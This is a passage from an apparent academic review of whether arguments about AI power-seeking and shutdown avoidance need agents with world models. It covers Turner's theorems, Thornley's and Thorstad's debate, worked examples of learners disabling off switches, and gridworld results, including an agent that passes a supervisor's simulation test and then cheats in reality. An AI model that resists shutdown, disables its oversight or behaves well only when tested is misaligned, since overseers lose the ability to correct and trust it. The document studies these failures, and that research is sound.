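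Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown that applies more widely, but only to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. For such an agent, only the states it ends up in matter. If the vacuum robot can move freely between the hall, the bedroom and the living room, stay in any of them, or let the owner turn it off for good, it has four states in which it can stay. The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the 10 in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best policy is to settle in one of the rooms. If two states tie for the highest reward, shutdown is never the only best outcome.

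With 99 rooms, 99% of permutations would favor staying on. But a robot with a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 0 cares about little beyond the next state, and being off may be as good a next state as any. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the shutdown result about optimal actions to discount factors just below 1.

### An optimal policy need not contain a model

The theorem depends on the transition function, which determines which states the robot can reach and where it can stay. Nothing in the theorem describes the inside of the robot, so it makes no difference whether the policy comes from a planner, a neural network or a table of numbers. The robot that plans its route and the robot that has learned two values follow the same policy in the hall, so the theorem applies to both in the same way.

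This gives the optimization reading less support than it seems to, because the theorem applies only to optimal policies. An optimal policy takes the best action in every state it might reach, including states that are new to the agent. The chess robot that wrongly expected to win 1,000 games with or without its plug is not optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent acts as well as if it had true beliefs about shutdown, without assuming that it has them.

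A robot in a flat with four states could meet the theorem's conditions by trying every action in every state often enough. The database agent can't try every action in every situation that might arise in a company's computer systems. If it acts well when an engineer first announces a shutdown, either its training covered something very similar or it can work out what the shutdown would do. So the theorem does not require a world model, but it is hard to see how an agent in a large environment could come close to meeting the theorem's conditions without one.

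The result also depends on what counts as a state. If a chatbot chooses one of ten replies on each of five turns, and a state is the text it has written so far, there are 100,000 possible endings. Each first reply leaves 10,000 of them open, so the theorem predicts no tendency to favor one over another. This is true even of a reply that makes the user close the program, provided the description still counts what the chatbot would have written afterwards. The theorem predicts a tendency to avoid shutdown only if the description represents shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. Whoever applies the theorem has to choose whether to describe the situation that way, and the chatbot's own network may represent it differently.

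### Does the agent have to be optimal?

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. A decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever its settings make it favor $A$, some permutation of those settings would make it favor $B$. The settings might be the utilities the decision-maker assigns to outcomes, or the rewards developers use to train it.

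Their example reduces the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility maximizer chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry, and swapping death's with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Each assignment that favors death therefore has two counterparts that favor survival, so four of the six possible assignments favor survival. In general, if there are $n$ such swaps and they all give different results, at least $n$ times as many permutations favor $B$ as favor $A$. For the vacuum robot, $n$ is 3, which again gives three quarters.

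Decision-makers that don't maximize utility can also qualify. One that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 also qualifies. Turner and Tadepalli's condition excludes a "stubborn" rule that chooses death whatever its settings. Picking at random requires no knowledge of ghosts, so the condition clearly doesn't require a world model.

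It does require, however, that the decision-maker be able to reach the possible outcomes, and that something has found the actions that lead to them. Otherwise, the number of outcomes doesn't matter. The random picker survives two thirds of the time because the example lets it bring about whichever outcome it picks. Suppose instead that Pac-Man picks a direction at random, with the ghost on the left and both fruits on the right. He now dies half the time. If three of four corridors led to ghosts, he would die three quarters of the time, however many kinds of fruit lay at the end of the fourth.

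For trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. They discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is full of deadly traps and was long very difficult for AI agents because its rewards are so rare. If a training method never got an agent past the first room, moving the reward from one later room to another would barely change the agent's behavior, so developers couldn't retarget the method toward those rooms. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

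This fits the optimization reading better than any of the informal arguments, since it makes no claim about how the trained agent works. But the theorem describes a tendency across all the ways developers could have set the rewards. If the developers of the database agent reward it for stopping when an engineer tells it to, and it learns to stop, that is one of the minority of cases the theorem allows, not a counterexample.

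### A trained agent in an unfamiliar situation

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal, meaning a set of internal representations of outcomes it favors and disfavors, which they simplify to a reward function. The agent's actions in training must have been optimal under this reward function, but it doesn't have to be the one the developers used. They call the set of all reward functions that meet this condition the training-compatible goal set.

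They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal "reach the coin" and the goal "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that no state it can reach from there came up in training, so training doesn't constrain how the learned goal values those states. Swapping the rewards of those states therefore gives another training-compatible goal. Some of the states are recurrent, which means the agent can return to them repeatedly. In their version, the agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' version it keeps collecting the off state's reward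 forever.

Suppose the agent can reach a recurrent state on its third step and return to it every two steps. The discounted number of visits is

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 4.3 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If shutdown has reward 10 and the recurrent state has reward 2, repeated visits are worth about 8.5 and the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards, the visits are worth about 43 and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent stays on. The swap is certain to change the agent's choice only if the discounted number of visits is greater than 1, which here requires $\gamma$ above about 0.71. With $n$ recurrent states that meet this condition, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favor avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. Nine such states give nine tenths.

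To turn this proportion into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and finite sets of states and actions.

Their list omits an assumption that the proof needs, that the agent acts optimally for its goal in the new state. Their definitions guarantee optimal behavior only on the training data. A table of values learned in training has no useful entry for a state the agent has never visited, and an agent can know which outcomes it favors without knowing which actions lead to them. To choose well in a new state, the agent must carry over some knowledge of what its actions do. The CoinRun agent did carry over a skill, but running and jumping toward the end of a level works much the same way wherever the coin is.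 It is harder to work out for the first time that a particular command will end one's own process. Krakovna and Kramar never mention a world model, but their argument thus comes closer to the knowledge reading than Turner and Tadepalli's does.

### Prediction as a premise

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the requirement explicit in a 2024 theorem. As Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent is in a state where it can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, there is some probability of a press. The agent can lower this probability by trying to prevent a press, or raise it by trying to press the button itself.

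Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. He also assumes that it prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, and that it doesn't care if probability moves between prospects it finds equally good. The agent cares about manipulating the button only because of what follows. It also reasons by backward induction. For each available action, it predicts what it would choose next in each state that might result, and uses those predictions to decide what the action is worth now.

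Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects to happen with one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. If the database agent thinks the engineer has a 90% chance of shutting it down if it does nothing and a 40% chance if it stalls, and it prefers the future in which it stays on, it will stall.

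Thornley's theorem can't apply to a system that makes no predictions, because it would have no expected futures to compare. The agent must also predict its own later behavior. Suppose the database agent expects that, if it stays on, it will spend the night waiting for a password that nobody is going to give it. It may then have no preference between staying on and shutting down, in which case the theorem doesn't imply that it will stall. Taken literally, backward induction is a form of search, because the agent compares its actions by predicting where each would lead, including what it would do next.

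Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that staying on would have bad consequences, so an agent that cares about consequences should take it into account. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also violate Thornley's assumption that it is indifferent to manipulating the button, because stalling after a request is disrespectful in a way that stalling without one is not.

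This is a good objection, but it is no weaker if the agent plans. For a request to change an agent's mind for the reason Thorstad gives, the agent has to understand the request and predict what ignoring it might lead to. So the foresight that lets an agent see why shutdown would stop its work can also let it see why somebody wants the work to stop. What it does then depends on what it cares about. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to manipulating their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that such training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore people's wishes, and that the claim that it is so disposed needs its own argument.

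### Turner's revised interpretation

Turner no longer interprets his theorems as he first did. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals it might have conflict with ours. But he had already begun to doubt that reward functions describe the goals of trained agents. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

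A critic had once told Turner online that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and Turner had disagreed. He later returned to the exchange and wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error. He still thought that the theorems had interesting implications for internal utility functions over an agent's internal planning ontology (the set of things and situations in terms of which it makes its plans), but not for optimal policies for a reward function. In 2024 he added that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first paper, so that it would stop misleading people about what reinforcement learning is likely to produce.

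Under this interpretation, the mathematics stays the same, but the states are the situations that the agent distinguishes when it plans, the transitions are its own predictions, and the rewards are how much it values each situation. If the vacuum robot believes that it will turn back on in the hall an hour after the owner turns it off, its planning ontology contains no dead end, and the theorem no longer implies that most utility functions favor avoiding the off switch, even though the robot's belief is false.

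Turner's revised view therefore requires a world model, even though his original theorem does not. The revised view is somewhat less general, because optimal policies can take any form, but only a system that plans, or does something much like planning, has a utility function over a planning ontology.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to the leading theorems. His more recent paper on instrumental convergence concentrates on the original theorem by Turner and colleagues and develops three, including that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales has more power, in Turner's sense, when it is better placed to save them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that they don't yet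 understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone. Knowing that an agent plans doesn't establish that its power-seeking would disempower people, although a planner is more likely to notice if other people's control over resources gets in its way.

Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment is the challenge that bears most directly on world models. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in various ways. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If the vacuum robot has three rooms to stay in and Dreamland contains 97 states, 97% of the permutations now favor going to Dreamland.

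Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realize that the sheep states are all much alike and value them about equally. That is plausible, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, as the original argument about shutdown did.

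In an online discussion, someone raised a similar challenge to Turner's Pac-Man example by suggesting a description of the game with an enormous number of distinct "game over" states. Turner agreed that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, provided that reward functions could distinguish those states. But he thought that whether they could was a factual question about how the agent represents its environment, and that they couldn't. The same answer works for Dreamland. If the vacuum robot's possible goals are all about dirt, the 97 ways of counting sheep are equally worthless to it, so there is no reason to count them separately.

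This answer is better if the agent is known to plan, because a planning agent has a representation of its situation that researchers could in principle examine. It is less clear what would determine how many kinds of shutdown there are for an agent that acts from habit. Anyone who gives this answer also concedes a good deal to Thorstad, because we need to know roughly what the agent's goals could be about before we know which states to count, and we were supposed to learn something from the theorem without that information.

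### What permutations say about an actual agent

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on a rearranged version of them. If it values being off more than anything else it can reach, it will shut down, even if most permutations of its values would make it stay on. He thinks the theorem would matter if the agent could easily have had those other values, so that its willingness to shut down was luck, but he doubts this is true of agents that can learn what people value. He gives the example that he would help an old lady across the street, and that having the options to rob, blackmail or murder her doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime.

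Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking only when we have no other information. They add that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So the theorem is best understood as supporting a default expectation that evidence about training can overturn. It gives much more reason to worry about a training process that leaves the agent's goals largely to chance than about one that doesn't.

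Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the agent's training, so their paper can serve as a reply to Thorstad. Thorstad responds that they assume training has no influence on how the agent behaves in situations it hasn't met. He imagines coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal this one, because it has learned about theft and not just particular snakes. Similarly, an agent that has honored many requests to stop may honor a new one in an unfamiliar setting.

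A weaker form of the result holds even if some goals are more likely than others. Suppose training makes each goal that favors shutdown ten times as likely as any goal we get from it by swapping rewards. With nine recurrent states, the guaranteed minimum chance that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 90% to 9/19, or about 47%. With 99 recurrent states, it is still 99/109, or about 91%. But this argument fails if the agent has learned something general, such as to stop when told to, because that lesson counts against all 99 alternatives to shutdown at once, and adding more states doesn't weaken it.

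If we know that the agent plans, we can be more confident of the premise missing from Krakovna and Kramar's list, that the agent will pursue its goal competently in a situation it has never met. But planning doesn't make all compatible goals equally likely or show which one the agent has. If we know the goal as well, we don't need to count permutations. An agent that wants only to finish moving the records, and can foresee that shutdown will stop it for good, has a reason to stall the engineer, no matter which actions would be best under the other 23 arrangements of its rewards.

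## Can trial and error alone teach a system to avoid shutdown?

An agent that can't foresee what shutdown does might still learn to prevent it if shutdowns keep cutting off its rewards during training. Riedl and Harrison (2017) say it is theoretically possible for a system that keeps learning while it works to discover that its kill switch reduces its long-run reward, and to learn to disable the switch or stop the operator from using it.

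### A switch worth disabling

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it works. At the end of each step, there is a 0.2 probability that someone switches it off, after which it receives no more reward in that run. The agent can instead spend a step disabling its off switch. It receives no reward for that step, and someone can still switch it off at the end of it, but if the agent stays on, nobody can switch it off afterwards.

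An agent that always works gets 1 now and has a 0.8 chance of being in the same position a step later. An agent that disables the switch gets nothing now and has a 0.8 chance of collecting 1 on every later step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{work}} = \frac{1}{1-0.8\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{disable}} = 0.8\gamma \times \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, always working is worth $1/(1-0.72)$, or about 3.57, and disabling the switch first is worth $0.72 \times 10 = 7.2$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are about 1.67 and 0.8, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch is the better choice only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.76. An agent that knows everything about its switch can therefore still have no reason to disable it, if it discounts later rewards heavily enough.

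Two agents face this task, both with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first is a planner whose programmers gave it the rules. It does the calculation above and disables the switch on its first step, although nobody has ever shut the agent down.

The second agent is a Q-learner. It starts with a table of zeros, has a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, and occasionally picks an action at random. Its engineers restart it after every shutdown and end any run that reaches 1,000 steps. It works at first, because working is rewarded immediately, and its entry for working settles around 3.57. The first time it happens to disable the switch, its entry for disabling stays at 0, because the step gives no reward and leads to a situation for which the table still holds a 0. If the switch doesn't fire, the agent works undisturbed for the rest of the run, and its entry for working with a dead switch climbs toward 10. Each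 later attempt moves the entry for disabling a tenth of the way toward a target that averages 7.2. After about seven such attempts, that entry overtakes the one for working, and the agent starts every run by disabling the switch.

It now behaves just like the planner. Its table lists values of about 7.2 for disabling the switch, 6.2 for working one more step first, and 10 for working once the switch is disabled. No entry records that the switch turns the agent off, or that the disabling action leads to the state where the switch no longer works.

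The difference reappears if the engineers change the rules so that tampering with the switch ends the run at once. If they tell the planner, it finds that disabling is now worth 0 and goes back to working on its next run. They have no way to tell the Q-learner, which tries to disable the switch as usual and is shut down. Its entry for disabling falls by a tenth, to 6.48, and a second shutdown takes it to 5.83. That is below the entry for working, so the agent tries working instead. But the entry for working was so high only because the agent could disable the switch a step later, so it starts to fall too, and the agent keeps returning to the switch. Only after about seven shutdowns does the entry for disabling, now $7.2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 3.44$, drop below the 3.57 that working is really worth. Bad luck while working can add a few more shutdowns.

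### The button in the warehouse

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave two learning algorithms a choice much like this one. The agent has to cross a warehouse, represented by a small grid, and must go through a narrow corridor to reach the goal. On one tile of the corridor, it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends. It can prevent this by first taking a detour to step on a button. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

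*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, counts 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the route past the button. An agent that gets through therefore earns 42 by the direct route and 38 by the route past the button. An agent that gets stuck earns −100, which brings the average for the direct route down to −29. To maximize its average reward, an agent should therefore press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't press it, and they scored safety with a second measure, hidden from the agent, that counted only the episodes without an interruption.

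"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports training two algorithms for a million steps each in an environment where pressing a button disables the agent's off-switch. A2C adjusts its policy toward actions that turned out better than it had estimated, and Rainbow is an extension of DQN. Neither has a component for predicting the next state. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it.

Trial and error alone can teach a system to avoid shutdown, at least in a small grid. A2C, which has no built-in model, learned to disable its off switch because it had collected more reward in episodes where it did. It had plenty of chances to learn this, since a million steps make at least 10,000 episodes. The Rainbow result is more surprising, because Rainbow was trained to collect the same reward and had just as much practice.

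### Why some learners ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong had given a reason to expect this in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They worried about a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, an operator shuts it down and carries it in. The designers still want the robot to fetch boxes, but the shutdowns reduce the reward it gets from going outside, so it may learn to stay in.

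They begin their remedy by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, rather than as an event in its surroundings. The robot carries out the operator's instructions for a while, as if it had decided to do so itself. Whether it learns to avoid overrides then depends on a detail of its learning rule.

Q-learning's update uses the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

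$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

If an operator forces the agent to take a useless action in state $s'$, Sarsa uses that action as $a'$ in its update, which lowers the value of the action that led to $s'$. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best action in $s'$, whether or not the agent got to take it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a small task to show that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions. An agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, or go back and forth between two places and earn 1 per step. In the second place, an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$ and no interruptions, going back and forth is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half of the visits, going back and forth is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then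 learns to stay put, where it is never interrupted. Q-learning keeps going to the second place despite the interruptions, because it values that place as if it will be free to choose its actions there.

Sarsa needs only a small change. During an override, it can update its table with the action that its own policy would have picked. So changing one term in the learning rule can sometimes remove a learned tendency to avoid interruption, without teaching the agent anything about operators or adding a penalty.

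The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the operator can't interrupt it every time from the start. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. So the proof covers an operator who steers a robot away from a cliff and then hands back control, but not one who scraps the robot.

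### Two ways to record the same interruption

This result is consistent with the worked example, in which the Q-learner learned to disable its switch. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) explains why. Q-learning ignores changes to which action the agent carries out, but it does learn where each action leads. In the worked example, working leads to the off state a fifth of the time, and because this is part of the task, it lowers the value of working.

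The Rainbow result depended on this distinction too. When the agent tried to go left through the corridor and the interruption mechanism made it move up into a wall instead, Leike and colleagues had Rainbow learn from "up", the action it had carried out, which required a small change to their program. Had Rainbow learned from "left", it would have found that going left sometimes left it stuck for the rest of the episode, and it would have had a reason to press the button. So the same algorithm on the same grid can learn to disable its off switch or to ignore it, depending on whether the programmers record the action it tried or the action it carried out.

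Programmers don't have this choice for most real shutdowns. They can describe an operator taking over a robot's steering as a change of action. But if an engineer kills the database agent's process, there is no next action to change, and the event looks much more like the switch in the worked example.

Langlois and Everitt found that Leike and colleagues were not quite right to suggest that what matters is whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa and A2C do. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the off switch, but a version much like the repaired one, which is still on-policy, left it alone, as Q-learning did. An evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a policy and keeps whatever scores well, also disabled the switch.

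Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another of the gridworld tasks, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. They had learned to disregard any interference with their choices, whether it came from a supervisor or from damage they had done to themselves.

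In one of Langlois and Everitt's tasks, a supervisor tests the agent's policy in a simulation before letting the agent act in reality. The agent can work in either setting, and in both it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. In reality, honest work earns 2 points and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

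The Q-learning agent chose reality and cheated both there and in the simulation, so the supervisor kept catching it. The ordinary Sarsa agent chose the simulation instead, where nobody checks, and cheated there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality.

An evolution strategy doesn't represent the supervisor or the separate steps of the task. It only compares policies by their total reward. After ten million steps, that was enough to find the policy that passes the test and then cheats. Langlois and Everitt compare this behavior to the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom warned about, and an observer who saw only the finished policy could easily mistake its behavior for a plan to deceive the supervisor.

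Conversely, an agent that plans can ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong consider an idealized agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that goes through a list of possible models of the world. It follows the best plan for the first model that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random. They prove that a version of this agent can also be safely interruptible, and offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The agent has excellent foresight, but it plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and foresight leads an agent to resist interruptions only if it foresees them.

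### Ramps and boxes

The arguments predict that agents will acquire resources as well as avoid shutdown. The best-known example of a model-free system acquiring resources comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated players at OpenAI with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. At each moment, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the reverse. Players could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no points for touching them. Before each round, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move.

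At first the players only ran. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to bring a ramp and jump over the wall. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using.

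This is a clear case of agents taking control of resources, and denying them to others, to achieve a goal that isn't defined in terms of resources. It supports the optimization reading, because the training method required no model of the game. The hiders started to lock the ramps away only after the seekers had learned to use them and the hiders had lost millions of rounds. A hider that understood ramps could have removed them before the seekers learned to use them.

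The players' networks may still have contained predictive knowledge, since a network can learn things that its training method doesn't require. Baker and colleagues looked for such knowledge indirectly, by training the players further on new tests of skills such as navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects. On several of these tests, experienced players learned faster or reached better final results than networks starting from scratch. But the differences were modest, and Baker and colleagues concluded that much of what the players had learned was entangled and hard to reuse.

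The Machiavelli benchmark, from 2023, tests for power-seeking in text-based games about people. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a test set of 30 games, with labels for the points each action earns and the harm and power it involves. An agent's power score adds up physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being and social influence over a whole game, averaged over many games. It measures the influence the agent used during the game, whereas power in Turner's sense is about what the agent could have achieved. The score also can't distinguish an agent that understood how influence would be useful from one that had simply earned more points when it had some, because both could make the same moves.

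### Testing for habit

Telling such agents apart requires changing something and seeing how they respond. Adams and Dickinson did this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets nauseating to the rats. The lever has to be absent while the rats learn to dislike the pellets, and it must deliver none when it comes back. Otherwise, the rats could learn from experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a rat pressing only from habit would eventually stop. With these precautions, a rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing the lever brings pellets and that pellets make it ill.

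We can give the agent with the switch the same test. We first let it learn to disable the switch under the original rules. We then start some runs with the switch already dead, and give no reward for work in those runs until the agent has learned that such work earns nothing. Finally, we start an ordinary run and watch its first step. The planner works out that disabling the switch now leads to unrewarded work, so it leaves the switch alone. The Q-learner's entry for working with a dead switch has fallen from 10 to 0, but its entry for disabling is still 7.2, because that number changes only when the agent disables the switch. So it disables the switch, and will do so about seven times before it stops.

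A learner like DQN might pass this test even though it has no component built to make predictions. If its memory still contains an occasion when it disabled the switch, replaying that occasion will lower the value of disabling, because the update uses the new value of the situation that followed. Passing is therefore evidence that the agent has information about what leads to what and uses it to choose, as the knowledge reading requires, but not that the agent searches.

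van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, developed a version of the test for learning algorithms, inspired by such work on animals and people. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent lives in a space with an exit at each end. At first, one exit pays 4 and the other pays 2, and the agent trains until it reliably heads for the first. Then the first exit's reward drops to 1. The agent discovers this in a small area around that exit, which it can't leave except through the exit itself. Finally, it starts from the middle again. An agent that can connect the new fact with what it knows about the rest of the space should head straight for the exit that pays 2.

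The LoCA regret measures how much more training the agent needs before it does so, weighting each training step by the share of test runs that still fail. In a simple grid, a planner that learned a table of transitions and recalculated all its values had a regret of zero. Its regret stayed at zero when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly or added irrelevant information to its observations. Sarsa's regret was about 15,000 steps and Q-learning's was about 40,000.

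They also tested MuZero, which searches over a learned model and had set records on Atari games. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with a second exit at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. That is a clear improvement, but an ideal planner would have had zero regret on such a simple problem.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) then found that two other well-known model-based systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed to adapt. Both systems train their models on a store of past experience. With the old experience still in the store, the models kept overestimating the reward at the changed exit. Clearing the store corrected that estimate but made the models forget the rewards everywhere else. One possible solution, named in the title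 of the 2023 follow-up *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, is to forget only locally.

Even small planners can fail to adapt when a task changes. Wan and colleagues compared three table-based planners that learned the original task equally well, and only one of them adapted. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned about the exit never changed the values of other states. The third had learned to predict where it would be two steps later, but those predictions were only correct if it kept following its old policy. These two planners wandered back and forth and mostly earned nothing. Sarsa did better than either because it kept going to the old exit and collecting a reward of 1.

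These results suggest that the label "model-based" is a poor guide to how an agent will behave around an off switch. PlaNet is model-based on the search reading, since it uses its learned model to search for good sequences of actions before it acts. But if the consequences of disabling a switch changed, PlaNet might keep disabling it for a long time, much as the Q-learner did. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent's shutdown resistance would respond to new information has to test the agent itself.

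### Situations that come up only once

In devaluation and LoCA tests, the agent has already practiced all the relevant actions and learns only that an outcome has changed in value. A deployed agent may face a less familiar situation. When an engineer first messages the database agent about a shutdown, the agent may never have tried stalling anyone, and it cannot have experienced a permanent shutdown before.

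A table of values gives no information about an action the agent hasn't tried, and filling it takes many attempts. The Q-learner in the worked example could learn to disable its switch, and later to stop disabling it, only because the engineers kept restarting it. Without restarts, an agent that works without disabling the switch would last five steps on average, and its table would still be nearly empty when the switch fired.

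Both problems appear in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. In one task, a robot has to cross an island, and stepping into the water breaks it. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times, which would have required over 100 robots. In another task, Leike and colleagues trained both algorithms in one arrangement of a room with lava and tested them in a different one. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for an entire episode.

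A model can help in both kinds of situation because it lets an agent combine familiar facts in a new way. The database agent may know that a stopped process writes no records and that a certain command stops processes. It can then work out what the engineer's command will do to the migration, although nobody has used that command on it before. The planner in the worked example did the same when it disabled a switch that had never fired. But this works only if the model is accurate in the new situation, and the models that PlaNet and DreamerV2 learned were inaccurate in places the systems hadn't visited recently.

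One could object that trial and error isn't limited to a single agent's lifetime. During training, a shutdown is usually the end of an episode, and the agent starts the next episode with the numbers it had at the end of the last one. A deployed agent can be shut down for good only once, but it may have gone through thousands of shutdowns in training, and a habit learned there could well carry over to a real shutdown that looks similar. If the real shutdown looks different, the objection has the same difficulty as Carlsmith's argument without planning, because it needs the habit to generalize.

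The difference also affects how much warning developers get. If an agent learns to disable its switch by trial and error, its logs will show early attempts, most of them accidental, before the behavior becomes a habit. Developers can notice and penalize these attempts, or change the learning rule as Orseau and Armstrong suggest. An agent with a good enough model might not try until it is likely to succeed, and its earlier logs could look the same as those of an agent that would never try.

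<!-- Note to the editor: this section gives the Machiavelli benchmark's design but not its results. The researcher's note says the 2023 paper's page was refused as "not to be used" and asks you to confirm whether Pan's thesis (S14), which reports the same study, may be used. I had no such confirmation, so I did not draw on it. -->

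## Does being good at many goals already imply a world model?

The Q-learner learned to disable its off switch without storing anything about what the switch did, but it had only one task and could practice it repeatedly. The optimization reading is more demanding if the agent has to bring about many different outcomes, including ones it has never practiced. If no agent could do that without predictive knowledge, the optimization reading would amount to the knowledge reading for general-purpose agents, and it would hardly matter which one the arguments for power-seeking need.

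The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently without an internal one, just by reacting to what it senses. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of goals without a world model.

### Goals that force a bet

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. The agent receives a goal, and its policy picks each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in sequence, and its depth $n$ is the number of parts. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

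The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. With $\delta = 0.1$, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ must be at least 90% of the best policy's chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works, how it learned, or whether its preferences are consistent.

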